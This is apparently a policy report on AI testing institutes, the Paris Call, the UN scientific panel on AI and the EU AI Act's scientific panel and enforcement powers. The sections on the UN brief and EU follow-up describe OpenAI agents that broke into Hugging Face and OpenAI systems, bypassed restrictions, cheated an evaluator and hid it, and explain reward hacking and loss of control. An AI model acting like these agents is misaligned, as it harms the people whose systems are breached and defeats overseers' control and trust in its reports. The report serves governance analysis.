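The report's detailed results show that making the output more random lowered model E's success and barely affected model F. Its list of key findings swaps the two models, and the British institute's summary repeats the mistake.

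The members have since turned some of these lessons into common practice. By early 2026 they had agreed that testers should state what a test is for, publish enough for others to repeat it and report how uncertain the result is, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes their first guide for outside testers, which they presented in Seoul that July. The guide covers choosing tests, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and finding bugs. The members have not settled how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them, or how much detail to publish when it could help an attacker. Canada's institute favours openness about methods but would withhold, for example, data on biological weapons.

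### Who runs the tests

Adan and colleagues found that Singapore and Britain led and ran tests in all three testing exercises. Kenya and Canada have no recorded test runs in any of them, although Kenya's staff wrote tasks, translated, graded and analysed results. The United States took no part in the third exercise. In that exercise, the automatic graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, has no institute in the network, and Kenya had no control over the graders used on Kiswahili.

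Adan and colleagues call this a control gap, and they want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise. The published reports are weak evidence of who was excluded, because they may describe the leaders' work more fully and Canada may have chosen its role. Dividing the work also saves money. But a government whose experts only grade answers has to trust other members for the rest of the result, and the network was supposed to reduce the need for such trust.

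### Access by permission

Most of the models in the joint exercises were free to download, so the institutes did not need a developer's consent. The exercises therefore provide no information about the strongest models before their release. To test those, an institute needs the developer to provide the model early enough for the results to matter, ideally in a version without safeguards so that testers can see what it can do. Adan and colleagues point out that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that many rigorous tests require more than a model's inputs and outputs. A company can also withhold the model it is most worried about.

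Britain's institute began without legal power to demand access to models. Hersey (2024) reported in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that the government seemed to be leaning against requiring developers to submit to tests. Cooperation was still growing, and the British and American institutes had just tested an Anthropic model together. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Among the network's members, the European Union has the clearest legal power to demand access.

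American testing is still voluntary in late 2026 and has become more secretive. In August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It did not publish the framework, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key ones (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

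The American institute has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Most frontier developers are American, so if the institute closest to them publishes nothing, the other members of the network lose a source of evidence and a way to check their own.

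### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France announced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which governments and companies signed together. They promised to support outside testing "where appropriate", share alerts about serious incidents, and provide ways to shut AI systems down. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French Center for AI Safety said the declaration lacked teeth.

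The first signatories were six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* gives the full list, and others can still sign. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese company. Britain did not sign either, although it coordinates the network.

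"Where appropriate" appears to leave the choice to the developer, so the promise of testing adds little to the existing arrangements. The promise to share alerts is more useful, because a company can warn others about an incident without handing over a model, and an institute that hears of a failure at one developer can check other developers' models for it. But the alerts will leave out much of the industry unless Google, Meta and the Chinese developers join.

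### Lending approval

Some critics fear that publicly funded testers give companies the appearance of official approval. A developer can announce that a government institute examined its new model, and customers may conclude that the model is safe even if the testers had only a few days with a limited version. An institute that depends on the company's goodwill also has a reason to avoid findings that might lead the company to withhold its next model.

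The institutes reply that they measure and do not certify. The members wrote in Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) that nobody should read the results as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. They can also argue that refusing to test would leave the public with only the company's word. That is a good reason to test, but a disclaimer in a technical report will not reach most of the people who see the company's announcement. The institutes would help more by publishing how long the testers had, which version they saw and what they could not examine. The American centre's silence about its results is worst, because a company can still mention the test while nobody outside can read the result.

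The best argument for the institutes is that their findings have led companies to change their products. In the clearest public examples, companies fixed weaknesses but did not cancel a launch. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the American institute had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic said that a weakness found by government testers had led it to redesign part of its safeguards. Both accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in appearing responsive, and each company decided for itself how to act on the findings.

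## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member countries has one vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It is meant to serve all of those countries, while the network of testing institutes has ten members. The panel's 40 members do not test models but assess what published research shows, as Bengio's writing team does. Unlike that team, the Assembly's panel is appointed by the Assembly and reports to it.

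### What the governments agreed

The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot join. The Secretary-General runs an open call for candidates and proposes a list, from which the Assembly appoints the members. He must consider governments' nominees but does not have to choose them.

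Every candidate must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish them.

The panel must give governments one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and can also issue briefs on single subjects. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. They brief the Assembly up to twice a year and present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The same resolution created the Dialogue, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and other groups discuss policy. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI.

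The Assembly provided no new budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and invited voluntary gifts, provided they are made public. Members work unpaid, according to Citizen Portal. The Assembly also left open whether the panel will continue. It may decide this in the session that begins in September 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states promised to create the panel. The first members' terms run until early 2029, so governments that dislike the early reports will have a chance to end the panel before those terms are over.

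### Why no government approves the text

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but only after hard bargaining over who would control the panel. Ressa later said that independence had been contentious because developing countries know what it means to depend on systems they did not build and cannot inspect.

One dispute was over who would staff the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments were unwilling to give the job to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, so they called on the many UN agencies that work on AI. The office still has a large role. Its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and nine of the 21 support staff listed in the panel's first report work for the office, including the fundraisers. Another nine come from other UN bodies. The remaining three are editors from the United Nations University,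 who take instructions about content only from the panel.

Governments also failed to agree on detailed working rules. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that decides how to prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest. For the AI panel, governments settled for a vague resolution that did not say who would write such rules. The lack of line-by-line government approval was therefore partly unintended, because states could not agree on a procedure for it.

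Bengio has since given a reason of principle. According to UN Transcripts, he told journalists at the launch of the first report that people who had watched governments argue over the IPCC's summaries had advised the panel to keep science and politics apart. He said that mixing evidence with preferences distorts the evidence. Governments can argue about preferences at the Global Dialogue. The drawback, as with the *International AI Safety Report*, is that governments remain free to dispute the findings.

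### The appointment vote

Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Guterres said the panel would let all countries "engage on an equal footing" (Euronews, 2026).

The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The first complaint fits the panel poorly, since it can only publish reports. The second is stronger, because members from China, Russia and Iran help write those reports, but they hold only four of the 40 seats and no member has a veto. Members serve as individuals, so the US vote did not bar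 two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, from sitting on the panel.

The members come from 37 countries, and 19 are women, according to the United Nations. In March they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters but account for only a tenth of the members. Their small share helps the panel's legitimacy in most of the world, but it does not help the panel learn what American and Chinese companies know about their own models.

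### Forty authors and three months

The panel had to produce its first report by July, four months after its first meeting. On 19 June the co-chairs told the Assembly how the panel had worked, in a session recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members split into seven groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, after ranking the groups they wanted to join. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. The members met for three days in Madrid in April and more than 60 times online. A small editorial team, open to every member, dealt with urgent questions of wording.

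In Madrid, the panel's members discussed what to do if one of them rejected a conclusion that nearly everyone else accepted. They agreed that each member would read the finished text and either sign off or have a disagreement printed at the end, but nobody asked to have a disagreement printed. The members call the result a "broad consensus", which means that no member has to endorse every point.

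A strict rule of unanimity would have forced the panel to cut much of its text. Suppose each of the 40 members has a 2 percent chance of rejecting any sentence, independently of the others. On average, 98 percent of the panel would accept each sentence, but at least one member would object to 55 percent of the sentences (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). In practice, members can persuade one another, but they had only weeks to do so.

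The rule's weakness is that the panel has not said how many members must agree to form a broad consensus, so readers cannot tell whether a finding had 39 supporters or 25. Bengio spoke of points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed.

Ressa told governments that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because contested claims had needed the most evidence and negotiation. This is plausible for the gravest risks, since large groups tend to settle on cautious wording, but less so for ordinary facts, which a tired group can accept without checking. For example, the summary states that over 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the chapter on the economy the same statistic refers only to the United States and to jobs that did not exist in 1940. An outside reviewer might well have noticed the discrepancy, but the panel left consultation with outside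 experts for later.

### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its central finding is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. The panel concluded that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

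Control over the technology is just as uneven. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91 percent of these models. The panel argued that a country can use AI without having a say in it, because a country that rents foreign models and computers cannot inspect them or fully adapt them to local needs. It gave a medical example from Tigrinya, a language that 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

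This attention to poorer countries is the clearest difference from the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel also wrote far more about AI's benefits, and argued that these depend on the institutions around the technology. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved patients' sight because clinics were already in place to treat the people it identified.

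In a school experiment in Turkey, nearly a thousand pupils practised mathematics with no AI, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a version that gave guided hints. During practice, the chatbot improved results by 48 percent and the hints version by 127 percent. When the researchers later assessed the pupils, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse, while the hints version had reduced the harm. The ordinary chatbot had apparently helped pupils finish exercises without learning how to do them.

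Some of the panel's inferences are less sound. It cited one study which found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15 percent relative to other workers, and another that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Denmark. It concluded that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the first figure covers only the youngest workers, so the results could differ because the researchers studied different groups. Later in the report, the panel wrote that current research allows no clear conclusion about AI and jobs.

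The panel reached much the same view on deception and loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report*. This agreement is weaker evidence than confirmation from an independent source would be, because Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the report, and the panel repeatedly cited the report, including for the evidence dilemma. The agreement mainly shows that experts from 37 countries were willing to put their names to these concerns.

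### What it could not conclude

The panel listed seven areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's future effect on the economy. Cautious economists expect it to raise productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years, while others expect national income to be 5 to 7 percent higher over the same period. They disagree mainly about how quickly firms will adopt AI and whether it will create new kinds of work.

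The panel also found little evidence on whether rules for AI work. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and reported that hardly any come with a measure of their real effects. AI's environmental harms are hard to compare because companies have no common standard for reporting them. The panel also could not say how much AI raises the risk that terrorists or other private groups will cause a pandemic, although studies show that AI is reducing the expertise they would need.

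This list is honest and more useful to a research funder than most of the findings. But the panel, like Bengio's other team, did not rate its confidence in each finding, so readers who know which subjects are too uncertain for any conclusion still can't tell how secure each of the panel's conclusions is.

The military exclusion causes a different kind of gap. The panel left out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. A model that can help design a pathogen can do so for an army as well as for a private group, so the panel can assess only part of the danger from that ability, even if there is good evidence on the rest.

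### What governments had asked for

The panel wrote the report for the first Global Dialogue, which Estonia and El Salvador chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments had told the co-chairs at the Assembly's meeting in June what they hoped to find in the report. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, had the longest list.

| Who asked | Request or question in June | What the July report offered |
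|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China | Concrete recommendations, especially for developing countries | No formal recommendations, but options such as regional safety institutes and credits for computing time |
| European Union | How the panel would reflect scientific disagreements | A general statement that members need not endorse every point |
| India | As much attention to benefits as to dangers | Findings on science, health, education and farming |
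| Poland and Latvia | Which risks are most urgent or least appreciated | No ranking of risks |
| Russia | How far the panel had covered unequal access to AI | Shares of computing power and leading models held by the United States, China and everyone else |

France urged the panel not to be afraid to sound the alarm, while South Korea wanted policy driven by evidence, not fear. Several governments asked the panel for advice, and others warned against it. India told the panel to keep strictly to its mandate and avoid prescribing policy.

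Journalists raised the same question at the launch. A reporter from the news agency AFP pointed out that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change without enough effect. Bengio answered that scientists can campaign in their own names, as he and Ressa do, but that a panel that made recommendations would soon become a political prize. Guterres, who was freer to speak, told governments not to wait.

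Bengio's answer is good, but the panel did not fully follow it. Its members wrote that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems. They called a move from moderating content to regulating the design of systems "the most urgent governance shift required", and a UN-based platform for talks between developers, scientists and governments "one promising option". These statements may be sensible, but they are advice, and a panel inside the UN looks less detached when it calls a larger role for the UN promising.

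The panel also suggested that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, might help countries pool money and computing power. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* objected that a country could build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. The panel had made nearly the same point about access and control, and had said only that the fund "may help", so the objection applies more to Guterres's plan than to the panel's science.

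### The brief on the OpenAI agents

The panel issued its first brief on 21 September 2026, about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Between May and July the agents had also bypassed network restrictions, broken into parts of OpenAI's own systems, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The companies disclosed limited damage. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached several credentials and some internal datasets, and that the company had found no changes to its public models.

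The panel based *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. Researchers had long warned that loss of control would require a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that in this case all three had come together in a real system rather than in a laboratory.

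The panel drew two lessons in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The immediate one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver one was about training. Developers reward agents for high scores on tasks, so an agent that scores well without doing the task as intended gets the same reward, and training strengthens the trick. Researchers call this reward hacking, or reward tampering if the agent interferes with the scoring itself. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test, which fits this account. A more capable agent can find more such tricks and hide them better, so safeguards that work today may fail once agents understand and plan around them.

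The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI will stay controllable, and that stopping one incident does not show that people could stop the next. Even if one in five such incidents were impossible to contain, people would still have an 80 percent chance of containing the first.

However, the panel defines loss of control loosely, as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The summer's events did not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*. Under the panel's definition, a reader could argue that OpenAI had already lost control for a time, since its agents evaded its restrictions for weeks. Ministers who read both documents may think the danger has grown, when part of the change comes from the difference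 in definitions.

The brief also argues for international action on grounds that do not depend on catastrophe. AI failures can cross borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern. The panel offered as options the methods that aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity use to deal with this, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. Panel member Qinghua Lu warned that such methods might not be enough for agents that become harder to monitor.

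### Models or companies?

Some critics think the panel blames machines for what companies do. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, an article in Tech Policy Press, objected to the definition of AI in the July report. The panel had described systems that "perceive, learn and act" and learn from "experience represented by data", without mentioning the people who build them. The article argued that treating data as experience makes software sound human and steers policy in a particular direction. The September press release is open to the same objection because it describes agents that "adopt goals of their own" and "knowingly violate safety instructions".

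The July report as a whole is a fair defence against the charge. In it, the panel wrote that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release, and that choices about design and deployment are the main causes of harm to public debate. In September the panel put neglected cybersecurity first among its lessons. But the critics are right that language matters, because a company facing a lawsuit would much rather discuss its agents' goals than its own network settings.

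But an explanation that left out the agents' behaviour would also be misleading. An ordinary program does not search for gaps in the system that contains it, so engineers who plan for ordinary programs will not plan for agents that do. Better isolation would fix the problem if poor security were the only cause, but it would work only for a while if the training also produced agents that look for ways out. In either case OpenAI chose the method and ran the test, so the panel could describe what the agents did and still say plainly who was responsible.

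### Employers and donors

In June the European Union asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest when many of its members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Joëlle Barral, for example, came to the panel from Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese from the software company Salesforce.

Ressa replied that members disclose their interests continually, that the panel has confidentiality arrangements, and that it strictly limits who can see its documents or attend its meetings. She did not mention a rule that members must step aside when a discussion affects their employer, and members largely chose their own working groups. However, no company can have more than two people among the 40, and two members cannot block anything. A panel without anyone from industry would also know less about how companies build their models. Publishing the members'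 disclosures would let outsiders judge the conflicts of interest themselves and would have few drawbacks.

The panel's funding raises a similar problem. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, have funded its work or contributed in kind. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, an article in Tech Policy Press, criticized the panel for naming its donors without giving amounts or explaining how it manages their influence. The article also said it was unclear whether governments filter the text. The September press release answered this last point by stating that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings, but it did not address the concerns about donors.

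Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The ties are awkward for a panel described as independent, but they do not show that anyone changed a finding. The panel had just published a severe account of an OpenAI failure, which an investor protecting the company would be unlikely to want. However, someone with a stake in one company might welcome harsh findings about its rival. Readers need the amounts and the disclosures to rule out either kind of influence.

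The UN has made the panel's position more difficult. In the week of the July report, it emerged that the UN and its telecommunications agency, the ITU, were setting up a separate AI for Good Global Commission, with many technology executives as members. According to Common Dreams, Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, was to co-chair it with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, and the head of Amazon was to join. The commission has no authority over the panel, but the ITU supplies two of the panel's rapporteurs, and few members of the public will distinguish between the two bodies.

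### How much checking a brief needs

The panel released its brief as an "advance unedited version", two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. The resolution sets no procedure for outside review of either briefs or annual reports, and the panel discusses a brief for far fewer months than an annual report. The press release repeats one sentence of Lu's statement, a small sign of haste.

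If the panel had not published this version, it would probably have said nothing about the incident before world leaders gathered in New York. Bengio's other team appears to have issued no update on it. The panel also promised to post corrected versions and keep the earlier ones available, so readers can see what changes.

While governments were still negotiating, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed something like this in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), which suggested that working groups publish reports twice a year, and extra ones on timely topics, first as public drafts. For a subject as disputed as loss of control, the panel could go further and invite two or three named outside experts to publish comments beside the draft. That would take days rather than months and show governments where specialists disagree.

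### Since the brief

Several official responses to the break-in began before the panel published anything about it, so the panel's brief cannot have caused them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, a US House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve records. By early September the European Union was also investigating, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026). In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported.

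Other steps resemble what the panel discussed, but its influence on them is hard to establish because of their timing or because the ideas also had other sources. American and Chinese officials proposed their incident alert system the day before the brief came out. The Paris Call's promise to share alerts is close to one of the brief's options, but Chinese and Western scientists had already asked in Venice, two years earlier, for incident reporting.

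The most ambitious response has come from the UN itself. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Resolution 79/325 requires the co-chairs of that meeting to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. Those understandings will only contribute to the review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel continues.

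## The European Union's scientific panel and its power to raise an alert

The UN panel has no legal powers, so governments can ignore its warnings. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives a similar group of scientists a formal role. If more than half of the 60 experts on the EU's scientific panel suspect that a general-purpose model is dangerous, they can send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission (the EU's executive). The office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can demand documents, test the model and order the company to change it.

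### Who sits on the panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works. The European Commission picks the members from people who answer an open call. It must choose between one and three nationals of each EU country, and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, as long as qualified people apply. Nationals of these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the 60 seats, which leaves at most 12 for people from the rest of the world.

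The Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve for two years and can be reappointed. The Commission's list has 49 members from the EU, Norway and Iceland, and 11 from elsewhere, including two Americans, two Canadians and one Chinese researcher. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair.

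During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant interests of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations. These rules are stricter than the UN panel's, which don't bar company employees or require the declarations to be published.

The rules still leave room for judgement. Former employees of AI companies can join, and Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, is a member. So is Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, although Apollo has carried out a study with OpenAI. Excluding everyone with such links would rule out many of the people who know how to test frontier models. Yoshua Bengio sits on both this panel and the UN's, so the two are not fully independent of each other.

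### What an alert requires

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It can also send one if it has reason to suspect that a model belongs in the Act's strictest category, models with systemic risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce large-scale dangers and report serious incidents.

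The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the Commission can add others that are equally capable. The second ground therefore lets scientists correct for a crude threshold. The presumption doesn't cover a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, even if better methods have made it as capable as one trained with twice as many.

The panel can raise an alert on suspicion, a low standard of proof that suits a subject where the best evidence is often in a company's files. The voting requirement is harder to meet, since 31 of the 60 members must vote for an alert. The alert must give a contact at the company and explain the facts and the panel's reasons. It can also include evidence that members gathered themselves.

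The panel can also seek the company's own documents. The member leading a task, whom the Commission appoints, can ask the AI Office to request them if at least 20 members agree. The Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses. Only the lead member and up to two contributors may read what the company sends. This protects trade secrets, but as many as 57 members might vote on an alert without having seen the most important evidence.

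Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to either close the alert or use its powers, after informing a board of representatives from the member countries. If the Office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel answers. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, says alerts will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers, so the panel can make officials consider a danger but cannot make them agree that it exists.

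### What the AI Office can demand

The EU AI Office has three powers of increasing severity, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Office can demand documents, such as test results and summaries of training data. If these are not enough, or if the panel has raised an alert about systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model. For this, it can ask for access to the source code and appoint panel members to do the testing. Finally, it can order the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.

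The Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before testing a model or ordering changes. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and end the matter. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access is an offence. By contrast, most government testing institutes can see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

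The following case is invented. In early March, outside researchers publish tests in which a model made by a company called Larkspur breaks into copies of hospital computer networks. The model is on sale across Europe, and the Commission already classes it as posing systemic risk. Several panel members repeat the tests and draft an alert, and 34 of the 60 members vote on 8 March to send it. A week later the AI Office asks which version of the model they tested. The panel answers on 22 March, so the Office has until 5 April, four weeks after the vote. On 2 April it informs the member countries' board and asks Larkspur for the results of the company's own hacking tests.

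Larkspur's documents show only that its safeguards block simple requests. The Office therefore appoints two panel members to test the model, and they find that it still breaks into 3 of 20 practice networks with the safeguards on. In the dialogue that follows, Larkspur offers to check the identity of everyone who uses the model for security work, and the Commission makes this commitment binding. If Larkspur had refused, the Commission could have ordered it to withdraw the model. The maximum fine for Larkspur would be €15 million, because 3 percent of its €400 million turnover is only €12 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The two-week deadline applies only to the Office's first decision, so the model could stay on sale for months while officials study it.

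### The panel's first six months

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Amendments to the Act had come into force six days earlier. They gave organisations more time to meet the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and required the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources. They did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe noted, or change the articles on alerts, documents, evaluations or corrective measures.

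The Commission soon used the new powers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic agents. Its members then contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, any effects on the EU, and the changes the companies had made. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Office also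 asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

These questions are the clearest sign so far that the EU panel has had any influence. The UN panel had only published accounts of the OpenAI incident to study, while the EU's scientists helped question the companies. But the AI Office could have asked much the same questions without them. When the EU panel first met in person, on 23 November, it was still defining its first tasks, on subjects such as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It does not appear to have issued an alert or a formal opinion.

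An alert about the summer's incidents would have added little, because the Office was already investigating. The power will matter more if officials miss a danger or would rather not confront the company responsible.

The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If the courts read that exemption broadly, the panel could warn about an escaped prototype but the AI Office might have no power to act. Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

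### The code of practice

Scientists also shaped companies' duties through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives few details, and the code explains how to do so. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting. They produced three drafts before the final text and took comments from about 1,000 participants, including the companies. Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. He and three other chairs, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald, now sit on the scientific panel, where they will help to judge how well the code they drafted works.

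The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that one commitment requires a developer to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk within the company: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the risk management process works. For example, the head of a research team might own the risk from a new model, while an internal auditor checks whether the team followed the company's safety framework. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A regulator can check who holds each responsibility and what resources they have much more easily than it can check whether a company takes safety seriously.

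Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information.

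The code probably affects more decisions than alerts will, because it applies to ordinary work on every powerful model a signatory sells in Europe. It is less clear how much the code has changed companies' practices, since several signatories had published safety frameworks before it existed. In November a group of organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and the computing power used in training.

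### Thirty-six people

The AI Office would need many more specialists to do that. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. One of them, Brando Benifei, complained that European officials had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog.

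Access has also been slow. The Next Web reported that the EU spent months asking to see Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. The Office could not yet compel access at the time, so the next such request will be a better test of the law.

The panel adds expertise but little working time. Its members have other jobs, and the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office requests. They are therefore not paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative, although this is the task for which their independence matters most.

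### Who controls the panel?

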